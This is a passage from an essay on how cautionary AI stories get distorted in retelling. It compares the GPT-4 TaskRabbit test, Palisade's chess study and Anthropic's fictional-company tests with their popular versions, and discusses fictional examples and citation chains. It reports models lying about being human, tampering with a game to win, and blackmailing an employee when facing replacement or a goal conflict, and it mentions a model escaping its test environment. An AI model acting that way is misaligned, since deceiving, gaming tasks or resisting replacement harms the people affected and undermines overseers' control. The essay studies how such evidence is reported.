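Persuading an audience to act takes still more evidence, because a single true case shows only that the probability of harm is above zero. That may be enough to justify a modest response. Gupta and colleagues think that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model, investigating further and telling users about the failure, but that the case for restricting a model's release is stronger if researchers can show that the behaviour reliably causes harm. Some people object that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also asked for more evidence,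 which delayed regulation for years. Gupta and colleagues accept that people sometimes have to act on weak evidence, but they object to calling it strong.

Occasionally a single case is enough to justify a substantial response, because people were relying on the event never happening. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke out of its isolated test environment in July 2026, that one escape was enough to show that the isolation had failed, regardless of how often it would happen.

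## What must a retelling of a true case keep?

A retelling of a true case can still leave people with a false belief if it omits an important detail. Researchers published detailed accounts of three famous cases from 2023 and 2025, so anyone can compare those accounts with the versions that spread and see which omissions matter.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the usual version, GPT-4 ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It hired a human through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. When the human asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

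The story comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI condensed one of these tests into five bullet points. A much fuller record, with most of the transcript, is in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, and it differs from the usual version on nearly every line:

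| As people usually tell it | In ARC's record |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 decided to hire a human. | The prompt told it to hire one and supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. |
| It went online and found a worker. | It issued commands. A researcher carried them out in a browser and described the results. |
| It hired the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. | The job was to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, which the worker did without asking about robots. |
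| It thought of asking the worker for more help. | It planned to give the next CAPTCHA to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. |
| It lied about being a robot. | It did, and nobody had told it to. |
| The lie got it past the CAPTCHA. | The worker had solved one puzzle before asking the question, and solved another afterwards. By then the CAPTCHA had expired. |

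The lie is the only part of the retelling that the comparison confirms, and even that was a little odd. The researchers had supplied the name Mary, so the worker was dealing with an invented person from the start. The excuse about a vision impairment was close to the truth, since the prompt had told GPT-4 that it couldn't process images, and only the claim not to be a robot was plainly false.

The lie may not have achieved anything. Dharna and colleagues keep most of the context in their retelling, but describe the worker as "convinced" and conclude that GPT-4 already had a competency for social manipulation. The transcript doesn't establish either claim. The worker asked the question with a laughing reaction, had already done two favours for "Mary", and might have done the third whatever the answer was. The test is good evidence that the model would lie without being told to, but not that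 it was good at manipulating people.

One researcher cited the case in a paper as an example of a language model lying "spontaneously" to achieve a goal. A reader objected that this made the AI sound scarier and more competent than it was. The researcher replied that the description was accurate because nobody had suggested that the model lie. "Spontaneously" is a fair word for the lie, but readers who know nothing else about the test will probably think the plan and the hiring were spontaneous too.

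Other retellers added a motive. In The Spectator Australia's version, the chatbot lied "to protect itself", though nothing in the transcript threatened it. The blog essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes another version, which presents the hiring and the lie as perhaps the most frightening of GPT-4's behaviours. The blogger wondered, as any reader of the short version could have, how a program that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anyone, and looked for the answer.

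The same blogger then overcorrected. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have stopped when GPT-4 forgot that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, and that ARC moved the goalposts by pushing it back to the worker. The first job certainly didn't require lying about being human. But ARC explained that it helped the model past seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond its reach, which is sensible in a safety test. The help limits what anyone can conclude about GPT-4 working alone, but it didn't supply the lie.

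An honest version takes two sentences:

> In one run of a 2023 safety test, researchers told an early version of GPT-4 to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, gave it an account and money, browsed the web for it, and once wrote the next step of its reasoning. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered no and claimed to have a vision impairment, which nobody had told it to do.

### Tampering with a chess game

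Palisade Research's chess study has better numbers than the TaskRabbit story, but few retellings repeat them. Time (2025) reported the story before the study was published. Palisade set seven AI models to play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human or any of the models, and ran hundreds of trials with each. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by tampering with the game in 37 percent of trials, and DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of trials. Of the other five models, three tried only when the researchers gave hints, and o1 and o3-mini never tried.

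According to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never tampered without the hints, but did so more than two-thirds of the time when the researchers described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion".

Time's headline was "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats". In BroBible's *New Study Finds Artificial Intelligence Will Cheat*, "sometimes" had become "will". Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, told Fortune's readers that AI "often resorts to cheating" and apparently doesn't like to lose. But if all seven models count equally, the rate without hints was

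(37 + 11) / 7 ≈ 7 percent.

"Often" fairly describes o1-preview, but not AI models in general. TechRadar blamed "ChatGPT o1" and wondered whether to trust AI with anything, although o1 was one of the models that never tampered. Palisade Research made the same mistake in its fundraising post, which names o1 as the model that attacked the game and gives no rates.

People have argued most about the prompt's wording. The prompt told the models that their task was to win against a powerful chess engine. It gave them a command for submitting moves and invited them to look around and start a game. It didn't tell them to win by legal moves. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly".

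Palisade called the result hacking, which a critic in the comments on its fundraising post thought was unfair. The critic argued that most people take hacking to mean getting in where you aren't wanted, breaking through security, and taking an advantage that everyone agrees is wrong. Here the models had access to the files, there was no security, and nobody had mentioned a tournament. A programmer who wanted to see how Stockfish behaves in a lost position might innocently edit the same file.

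The critic compared the models to landscapers whom you ask to clear up a mess of branches. If they also knock down your white gazebo, you have learned something worrying about the landscapers. If they clear away your unlabelled sculpture made of sticks, you have only learned that you give bad instructions. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar complaint, which appears in the report by López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. Bergstrom objected to giving a model a task and then accusing it of cheating when it used the moves available to it. (López also wrote that Time's claims implied a basic form of consciousness, which Time's article never mentions.)

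A Palisade researcher replied that chess has well-known rules, that the models know them, and that most models followed them when given the same prompt. The critic answered that chess always has rules, so their existence doesn't show whether you are in a chess game or in a puzzle that contains one. That is true, but the other models' behaviour is still some evidence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered with the game when given the hint, so they were able to, but they almost never did with the plain prompt. Either they took the prompt as a request to play chess or the alternative didn't occur to them.

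Others defended the study without relying on the word. One commenter pointed out that nobody objects when people describe the circling boat in similar language, though its instructions were bad too. Another had seen people tell real AI agents to keep working until a program's tests pass, which is about as loose as Palisade's prompt. If people give instructions like that, it's useful to know how models respond to them.

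An obvious next experiment is to add an instruction to follow the rules of chess. If the models went on tampering, "cheating" would be the right word, and if they stopped, the critic would have been largely right about the prompt. The Palisade researcher suggested testing instructions of this kind and expected to run more experiments. For now, "hacking" is defensible as a name for what the models did, but most readers will hear an accusation in it. A speaker can avoid the argument by describing the action and the instruction:

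> In early 2025 Palisade Research told seven AI models to beat a chess program that was much too strong for them, without telling them to stick to legal moves. Two of them tried to tamper with the game without any hint, o1-preview in 37 percent of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of trials.

### Blackmail at a company that didn't exist

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked as assistants at fictional companies. In the first experiments, according to passages the blogger Simon Willison quoted, one of Anthropic's models read and handled all the email at a firm called Summit Bridge. In the best-known scenario, the model could discover from the email that an employee who could block its goal was having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee. Anthropic also tested models from other companies and found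 similar behaviour in all of them.

Anthropic's account included the test conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic said leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and warned that the researchers had set up the tests to limit the models' choices. Willison quoted Anthropic as writing that the models turned to harm when "we closed off those ethical options", and that the company knew of no such case in real use.

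A retelling can also overstate the caveat. Fortune described the tests as set up to "force" the models to act in certain ways. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, but a model could still have left the goal unmet. Most people would still blame an employee who blackmailed someone, even if that was the only way to keep the job. Leaving out the lack of alternatives makes the models look eager to do harm, while "force" implies that they had no choice.

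PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* shows how little room the context needs. "Can" presents the misbehavior as a possibility, and "if cornered" gives the main condition. The summary underneath is less careful. It keeps the word "simulations", but it reports that the models "often" chose harmful actions to protect "themselves and their mission".

Retellings can easily leave out the goal the model was assigned. In some scenarios the company planned to replace the model, and in others the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction. A speaker who describes an AI fighting for its life keeps the first kind of scenario and drops the second. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticise the study at length, leave out both conditions in their one-sentence summary, which mentions a fictional scenario, an affair and blackmail. They discuss the conditions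 later, but someone who borrowed just that sentence would miss them.

There are two true answers to how often it happened. Within the scenarios, harmful choices were common enough for Anthropic to stress how consistent they were across companies. Outside them, Anthropic knew of none. A percentage from the scenarios would be accurate, but listeners would be likely to apply it to the assistant on their phone, so the second answer is the one to keep if there is room for only one:

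> In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked for fictional companies. The models learned that they might be replaced or that the company no longer shared the goal they had been assigned, and the researchers had left them few harmless ways to achieve that goal. Models from every developer tested sometimes chose blackmail or another harmful act, but Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

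### Which details change the conclusion?

A detail belongs in a retelling if a listener who learned it afterwards would change their mind about what the case shows. Most details fail this test. Nobody's view of GPT-4 depends on whether it gave the TaskRabbit worker a five-star review, which it did. Five kinds of detail pass:

1. Whether it happened in real use or in a test. Without this, people will think that an AI system really blackmailed somebody. But "it was only a test" can hide something as well. The TaskRabbit worker was a real person, and nothing in the transcript suggests that anyone explained the experiment. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 498, with the worker as a harmed party, which is debatable but not absurd.

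2. What people told the system to do. When the instruction is missing, listeners have to guess at a motive, and "doesn't like to lose" is an easy guess. Scott Perry, the member of Congress who cited Palisade in a House hearing, said that the AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. If Perry meant the shutdown study, as seems likely, the goal was probably just to finish the maths problems that the researchers had set, so "its goals" gives the wrong idea.

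3. What people did for the system. Someone who hears that GPT-4 hired a worker will conclude that it could find its way around the internet and carry out a plan. OpenAI's report on the same tests described the early versions as ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources.

4. How often it happened, and in how many tries. It also helps to separate attempts from successes. About one in six of o1-preview's attempts to tamper with the game worked, so the study is stronger evidence of what the model would try than of what it could do.

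5. Which model did it, and when. o1-preview tampered more often in Palisade's preliminary tests than in the final ones, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in the meantime. The newer o1 never did it, and the still newer o3 did it more than o1-preview. Anyone who knew only one of these results would probably guess the others wrong.

A technical paper making a narrow point doesn't need all five, because readers can look up the rest. If the point is that a model can lie without being told to, for example, it doesn't matter who was clicking the buttons. A talk should include all five, because listeners will remember the whole story, including the parts the speaker wasn't relying on, and the extra clause takes a few seconds to say.

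### Who should have kept them?

Hubinger's point that researchers often can't foresee the public's reaction fits the TaskRabbit case fairly well. Hubinger didn't know the details but guessed that whoever wrote the passage had no idea it would attract so much attention. ARC wrote that the excerpt "received more attention than we anticipated", which supports this guess.

But mentioning the hint didn't require anyone to foresee the attention. Careful readers of OpenAI's report could work out some of the context, because the report listed using TaskRabbit among the tasks ARC had tested. They couldn't learn that a researcher had done the browsing and rewritten a step of the reasoning, or that the CAPTCHA had expired. Vice's story about an "unwitting" worker quoted OpenAI's description. Its reporter could have asked for more, but most of the fault lies with the people who had the transcript and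 chose which lines to publish.

Retellings of the chess study went wrong at a later stage, after Time's report. Time printed the rates, named the models that needed hints, and reported a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, that the numbers were approximate. Writers who turned "sometimes" into "often" or "will" could have found all of this in Time. Palisade still bears some responsibility for the word "hacking", and it had more reason than ARC to expect headlines, since it gave Time the story in advance and exists partly to inform the public. The critic went further and accused Palisade of wanting headlines like Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*. One of Palisade's researchers disliked some of the coverage and wished journalists would explain that current models have little long-term ambition. That explanation would be useful, but Palisade's own fundraising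 post also left it out.

Anthropic did best in the comparison. Its warnings were prominent enough for a news reporter and a blogger to find and repeat, so a writer who left them out had to ignore them. Hubinger was therefore right to reject the suggestion that the company had hidden them in an appendix.

Summerfield and colleagues also want researchers to avoid words that imply beliefs and intentions. Hubinger firmly disagreed, arguing that this would make papers much harder for ordinary readers to follow without improving the science. The three cases mostly support Hubinger's view. It is hard to describe what GPT-4 told the worker without calling it a lie, and "blackmail" is the name for what the models did in Anthropic's scenario. Words that supplied a motive, such as "to protect itself", misled people more often, and the retellers added those.

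People who use these cases to argue for AI safety today have the least excuse for leaving out details, because the transcript, the rates and the warnings have long been public. Prominent people also repeat the stories. By Palisade's account, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio mentioned the chess study in a conference talk, a CNN interview and an op-ed, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, mentioned it on a podcast. Few people who hear about the study this way will read it.

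A member of Congress is unlikely to read the original source and will depend on whoever gives the briefing. The briefer should put the conditions in the same sentence as the behaviour. "When researchers told the model to win and didn't mention the rules, it tampered with the game" is harder to shorten into something misleading than a dramatic sentence followed by a caveat.

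## Does labelling a story as illustrative work?

Sometimes a speaker has to make up a story because there is no true case to retell, as with an AI system that kills its operator. The usual proposal is that this is fine as long as the speaker labels the story as invented. That only works if listeners notice the label, remember it and treat the story differently because of it, and if people who repeat the story also repeat the label.

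### From King Midas to Lego blocks

Krakovna and colleagues handled this well in their 2020 article on specification gaming. They introduce the Midas story as a myth and tell it in a single sentence. Next they mention a student who copies homework, which is a familiar kind of cheating rather than a particular event. Then they turn to real cases, beginning with an AI agent whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A line under the animation names the 2017 paper that the case comes from, and the other animations of real cases have similar lines, so readers can easily see which stories they could look up.

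The article also contains a made-up case about an AI system that manages traffic. Krakovna and colleagues first describe it as "a real-world traffic optimisation task" and call it hypothetical only in the next paragraph. Someone skimming might be misled, but even without the later label, the first sentence describes only what "might" go wrong, not something that happened.

Without Midas, the article would lose a memorable comparison but none of its evidence.

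### Treating a film as a precedent

A longer story can mislead even people who know it is fiction. Yudkowsky argued this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), after finding that more than half the time, people first responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought this was a mistake even though they didn't claim that any of these stories were true.

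Part of the trouble is that writers choose events that are fun to watch. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, though this may be much more probable than heroes beating an invasion of monsters. Writers also have to commit to details. They can't say "I don't know", as a forecaster can, or give the hero a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent.

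Yudkowsky's next point is about where a discussion starts. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one future from 2^100 takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, the number of candidates left is

2^100 / 2^98 = 4.

Nearly all the work goes into reaching that shortlist. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work and has no reason to think *The Matrix* would be on the list. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can count possible futures, but the point doesn't depend on them.

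The most convincing part of the essay is a slip that Yudkowsky admits to. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he shouldn't be arguing this way about a fictional character. He knew the book was a novel. As he says of films, the story "is not believed, but it is available", and people use it as they would a historical case.

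This counts only slightly against a labelled story about tanks if the story just explains how a network could confuse tanks with clouds, because listeners can check that reasoning for themselves. It counts more against details that the reasoning doesn't need, such as a network that fails completely or a drone that resents its operator. It counts most against stories about how the future will go, because listeners have little to check and mostly remember the ending.

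A later story of Yudkowsky's drew much the same complaint. Two robot aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about a planet and then visit it. The planet is present-day Earth, and it matches Klurl's examples surprisingly well. Yudkowsky had introduced the piece as nonfiction in the form of a fictional dialogue. One critic thought this made the ending a way of "cheating evidence into play", since Klurl looked wise only because Yudkowsky had arranged for the examples to come true. The critic compared it to a story meant to show that prayer works, in which someone prays and then wins the lottery. That story would be no evidence for prayer, even though people do pray and do win lotteries.

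A defender replied with a story about someone who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. Most people would call that story fair because it is roughly what happens in real life. On this view, a story's fairness depends on how typical its ending is, so people who disagree about how the world works will also disagree about whether the story is fair. The defender also noted that Klurl repeatedly denies being able to predict exactly what they will find, but accepted that some readers might get the wrong impression anyway.

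Labelling the story as illustrative can't settle this argument, because everyone already knew Klurl was fictional and disagreed about whether the ending was representative. A teller can help by leaving the ending open. For example, "The network might have learned the tanks, or the trees, or the weather, and the test couldn't tell them which" explains the problem better than a single disaster does, and nobody will take it for a forecast.

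### Do readers discount fiction?

Psychologists have tested whether people give a story less weight when they know it is made up. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave 97 students an account, adapted from a true story in a bestselling book, of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some students saw it laid out as a newspaper report and others as a short story in a fiction magazine, with the source in bold at the top. The students then estimated how common such stabbings were and said how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Overall, the label had no detectable effect on these beliefs. It also had no detectable effect in two further experiments, with 69 and 274 students. In the larger one, some students read that the events were a doctor's dream.

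Many of the students didn't remember the label correctly by the end, so this result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. When Green and Brock asked what kind of story it was, about a third of the students in each experiment got it wrong or didn't know (32 of 95, 25 of 69 and 91 of 269, excluding a few who had read carelessly). In the second and third experiments, the label had been at the top of every page.

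Results were mixed among the students who did remember the label. In the second experiment, those who had read a news report were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients than those who had read fiction, scoring about 96 compared with 85 on a scale with a maximum of 120. The third experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Students in that experiment who had read about a dream were closer to the news readers than to the fiction readers, which is odd if people discount whatever they know to be unreal. In the first experiment, the fiction readers thought violence was more common than the news readers did.

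In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading. They also used a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to kill each other for food. This time only one of the 84 fiction readers and ten of the 81 nonfiction readers failed to identify the label afterwards. The story seemed to influence readers, who scored 4.75 out of 7 on questions about loyalty and friendship, compared with 4.50 for people who had read an unrelated story or none. Green and Brock again found no significant difference between readers told it was fiction and those told it was nonfiction, even when they left out the 11 who had failed to identify the label.

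The experiment was too small to prove that the label did nothing. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the two groups is roughly

1.96 × 0.63 × √(1/84 + 1/81) ≈ 0.19 points,

where 0.63 is the standard deviation of the readers' scores. The story's whole effect was only 0.25 points. Even if the two groups had scored exactly the same, the true effect could have been about 0.35 points for history and 0.15 for fiction. So there is no sign that the label helped, but the experiment could easily have missed a label that cut the effect by half.

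Green and Brock's questions about beliefs concerned the world in general, such as whether malls are dangerous, and not whether the girl in the story had died. A speaker who begins with "suppose" mainly wants to stop the audience believing in an army project that nobody can trace. The label may well do that, especially if the speaker makes sure that everyone hears it. But the audience could still conclude that such failures are common, and these experiments give little reason to expect the label to prevent that.

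How absorbed people were in the story did make a difference. In the fourth experiment, some students had to look for words that a child of nine or ten wouldn't understand. They were less absorbed than the others and less influenced, scoring 4.65 compared with 4.86 for ordinary readers. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked students to circle anything in the story that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about four things on average, and the less absorbed half between ten and eleven. Noticing more false notes might have made students less absorbed, rather than the other way round. In a later study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, the more absorbed readers also tended to find the story more realistic.

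A one-sentence mention of Midas is too short to absorb an audience. For a speaker who only wants to explain an idea, cutting details such as the vault, the mainframe and the proud generals probably matters more than the exact label.

### The facts in the background

People may believe the background details of a story even when it is clearly labelled as illustrative. Readers of a novel set in Paris know that the characters are invented but assume, usually correctly, that the streets are real. When a speaker says that a story about an army is made up, listeners may still assume that armies use neural networks as the story describes, or that nobody can find out what a network has learned.

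In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained claims about the real world. Readers relied on the stories even when they contradicted fairly well-known facts. Shortly after reading, they could usually tell which information had come from the stories, but they were less accurate a week later.

Warning people doesn't seem to help much. In the first experiment in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students relied on the stories just as much after a warning that fiction contains errors. In the second, every student got the warning and some got much easier stories, which should have freed their attention for spotting mistakes but didn't help either. In a third experiment, students relied on the stories less, but the effect didn't disappear. A general warning leaves readers to work out which claims are wrong, so a speaker would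 do better to say which parts are invented and which are true, for example, "I made up the army, but networks really do learn the background sometimes."

There is also some evidence that the effect grows with time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, had 58 people read a 19-page story about a fake kidnapping in Heidelberg. The characters made 16 factual claims in passing, and half were false in each version of the story, such as that exercise weakens your heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story for comparison. On a nine-point scale, false claims moved people 0.34 points away from the truth straight after reading and 0.61 points after two weeks. By then, people were also about as confident in their answers as the comparison group.

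The false beliefs clearly lasted for two weeks, but it is less clear that they grew. Appel and Richter tested different people at the two times, and the change in the false claims alone is only about one and a half times its standard error:

(0.61 − 0.34) / √(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 1.5.

That could easily be chance. The result they reported as significant was a wider gap between true and false claims, partly because people agreed slightly more with the true ones.

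Their explanation was that people forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim. They hadn't tested this, but suggested that the growth might disappear if people were reminded of the source when asked about their beliefs. If they are right, listeners will forget a label given at the start of a lecture before they forget the story, so it would be worth repeating the label on the handout.

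Other researchers have replicated the basic finding that fiction changes beliefs, but not every refinement of it. Appel and Richter report that one early study found a story less persuasive to students when it was set at their own university, while later experiments found that it persuaded them wherever it was set. Appel and Maleckar report consistent support for the claim that absorbed readers are more easily persuaded. Researchers disagree about why fiction changes beliefs. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that remembering or forgetting the source can't explain everything, and that nobody has yet offered a unified account of how people process fiction differently from fact.

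None of these experiments involved AI, and most of the stories were several pages long. A thirty-second anecdote probably absorbs people less, though a lecturer may be more believable than a fiction magazine. The results are not a reason to give up fiction in teaching. Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012) point out in *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom* that stories help students learn true things as well as false ones, which makes it more important to get the background facts right.

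### The classifier that was meant to fail

A label doesn't help people who never see it, however well others remember it. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow is a good example, because the researchers stated plainly what they had done.

Ribeiro and colleagues built the husky-and-wolf classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of a picture influence a classifier's prediction. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people would notice.

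Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The study is small, but it supports a useful claim about LIME. It doesn't measure how often a classifier learns to rely on snow when nobody has deliberately trained it to.

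In June 2017 the data scientist Evgeniy Nikolaychuk told the story in an interview, *Dogs, Wolves, Data Science, and Why Machines Must Learn Like Humans Do*. In his version, a neural network had simply "learned incorrectly" because the wolves in its pictures were on snow and the dogs on grass. He then told the tank story as fact and said that this sort of thing happens quite often. Branwen noticed the change in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and joked that in another 25 years students might hear that ecologists had once trained the network to count wolves.

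In July 2017 Sameer Singh, whose group had developed LIME, gave a talk about it at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and the label also disappeared from the coverage on the university's own website. *Husky or wolf?* (2017), UCI's short notice about the talk, says that one of Singh's students made a classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first". The full write-up, by UCI Applied Innovation, explains that the classifier was only recognising snow, but doesn't mention that anyone had chosen the pictures to make this happen. Singh may have explained this to the audience.

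*Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a blog post from the software company Aveni, introduces the case as something that has "happened in real life". It also swaps the animals, putting the huskies in the snow and having the classifier mistake wolves for huskies.

The retellings kept the snow but left out that the photographs were chosen deliberately and that 12 students had suspected the background before seeing any explanation. Told as an accident, the story is about experts who were fooled until a clever tool came along. The real experiment is more reassuring about people, and arguably more interesting.

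Ribeiro and colleagues say very clearly that their classifier's flaw was deliberate, but their clearest statement of this comes in a separate sentence, after the description of what the classifier did. A writer in a hurry can summarise the behaviour without reading that far. The label would be harder to lose if it were in the same sentence as the behaviour, as in "To see whether people would notice, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to look for snow instead of wolves."

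### Which wording survives being quoted?

People quote sentences more often than paragraphs, so a good label should survive when somebody quotes only the interesting part. Here are four ways of telling the tank story:

| Wording | What is left if someone quotes only the interesting part |
|---|---|
| "There is a story that an army trained a network to spot tanks, and it learned to spot clouds." | Without the first five words, a report of a real event. With them, a story that may or may not be true. |
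| "Imagine an army that trains a network to spot tanks. It learns to spot clouds." | The second sentence, which sounds like a report. |
| "This never happened, but an army trained a network to spot tanks, and it learned to spot clouds." | Everything after "but", which sounds like a report. |
| "If an army photographed its tanks only on cloudy days, a network could learn to spot clouds." | "A network could learn to spot clouds", which is true. |

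The last version is the safest because whatever remains after careless cutting is still correct. This judgement is based on grammar and a handful of retellings, not on an experiment.

"There is a story that" also leaves open the question Kaufman asked in *Detecting Tanks*, whether this happened or someone made it up to illustrate a point. Gordon Rugg did better in a 2007 statistics textbook, which Branwen quotes. Rugg wrote that the story was "probably an urban legend" and began the next sentence with "According to the story". But a few sentences later he describes the researchers' "gleeful visions" and their failed demonstration to the military in the ordinary past tense, and anyone could quote those sentences as history. "Imagine" has the same problem if later sentences read as fact, so it works best if every verb stays hypothetical, as in "the network *would* pass the test, and the army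 *might* not find out until the weather changed".

For a story the speaker has just invented, "This never happened, but" is probably the clearest label to use with a live audience. Nobody can honestly say it of the tank story, because people know only that they have found no record of it. The label also has to come before the story. Colonel Hamilton called the drone story a thought experiment only after newspapers had reported it as a test.

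Some writers label a story as doubtful and then use it as evidence anyway. In a 2006 essay that Branwen quotes, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles calls the tank story "perhaps apocryphal" and then writes that it "shows" how differently machines may categorise the world. Hayles follows it with another "perhaps apocryphal" story, about American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War who supposedly kept firing at Iraqi tanks that were already destroyed, because destroyed tanks in their training simulators had always burst into flames. This time Hayles says what would follow if the explanation were right, and the first story needed the same condition. Writing "would show, if it were true" instead of "shows" adds only a few words, and it makes the writer notice how much of the argument depends on the story being true.

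Titles need labels too, because they are repeated more widely than the text under them. The AI Incident Database's description of the tank story includes the words "potentially apocryphal", so anyone who copies the description also copies the label. But the entry's title is "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", which looks like any other incident in a list of titles. "Tank classifier (unverified story)" would be shorter and would include the label wherever the title appeared.

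## What should a citation for a cautionary story contain?

Respectable sources for the tank story are easy to find. One is Hugh Cartwright's *Intelligent Data Analysis in Science* (2000). According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Cartwright seems to have copied or closely paraphrased the 1994 tutorial by Goodacre and colleagues, who had the story from a BBC programme broadcast "some time ago". Someone who cites the book is therefore relying on three scientists' memory of a television programme.

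Other citations lead to the 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which cites nothing. It also calls the story a legend, so it doesn't support telling the story as a real event. Letrud and Hernes (2019) found a similar pattern in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, which looked at 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing an academic myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 opposed it. Three myths are too few to give a general rate, but the study shows that a reference can look like support when the cited work is a rebuttal.

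### How copied references make a fact

The anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal described how this happens in "Academic urban legends" (2014), and used the same example in the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016). Rekdal had read in a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson that people think spinach is rich in iron because a misplaced decimal point made its iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin in the *British Medical Journal*.

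Rekdal considers several ways to cite this claim. A writer who cites only Larsson hides the fact that Larsson was repeating someone else. Adding recent books and journal articles makes the claim look stronger, but they all go back to the same sentence in Hamblin. "Hamblin, cited in Larsson" is honest, and reasonable when the original is hard to get, but Hamblin's article is online. Citing Hamblin without reading the article is a lie, though readers can rarely prove it.

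The last option is to read Hamblin, as Rekdal did. Hamblin gave no reference, name or date for the decimal error, and Larsson made several mistakes when repeating the story. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, adds that the citations lead to no 1930s study correcting the figure, and that different versions of the story credit different German scientists with the correction.

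The decimal point story is a good warning against carelessness, so people who care about accuracy like to tell it. Larsson told it in an article called "The dissemination of false data through inadequate citation". Rekdal lists a guide to writing scientific papers among the books that tell it without a reference. The tank story also appeals to people who care about accuracy.

These chains can also continue without a good story. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced a common estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the number. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, some of which had changed the number or its context.

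A rough calculation shows how quickly unchecked retelling can do damage. *Telephone Games*, about a statistical method that spread through careless citation, mentions a sample of 3,347 claims that psychology articles attributed to earlier research. In 9.5 percent of them, the writers had completely mischaracterised the findings. If every retelling of an AI story carries the same risk and nobody goes back to the original, the chance of the story surviving five retellings is

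0.905^5 ≈ 0.61.

Spoken stories probably do worse, since journal authors at least have the earlier article to hand.

### What existing records ask for

Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples deals with part of this problem. The earlier copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has separate columns for the original source and for whoever passed the example on, each with its own column for a link. The entry on Feldt's aircraft software, for example, lists a 1998 paper as the original and credits Lehman and colleagues with the story, so readers can tell that they reported the experiment but didn't run it.

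But the list has no column for how strong the source is. Tweets and journal papers are listed in the same column, so readers have to check each entry to find the weak ones. The list also has no separate place for the conditions of the experiment, which appear only if they happen to fit in the description.

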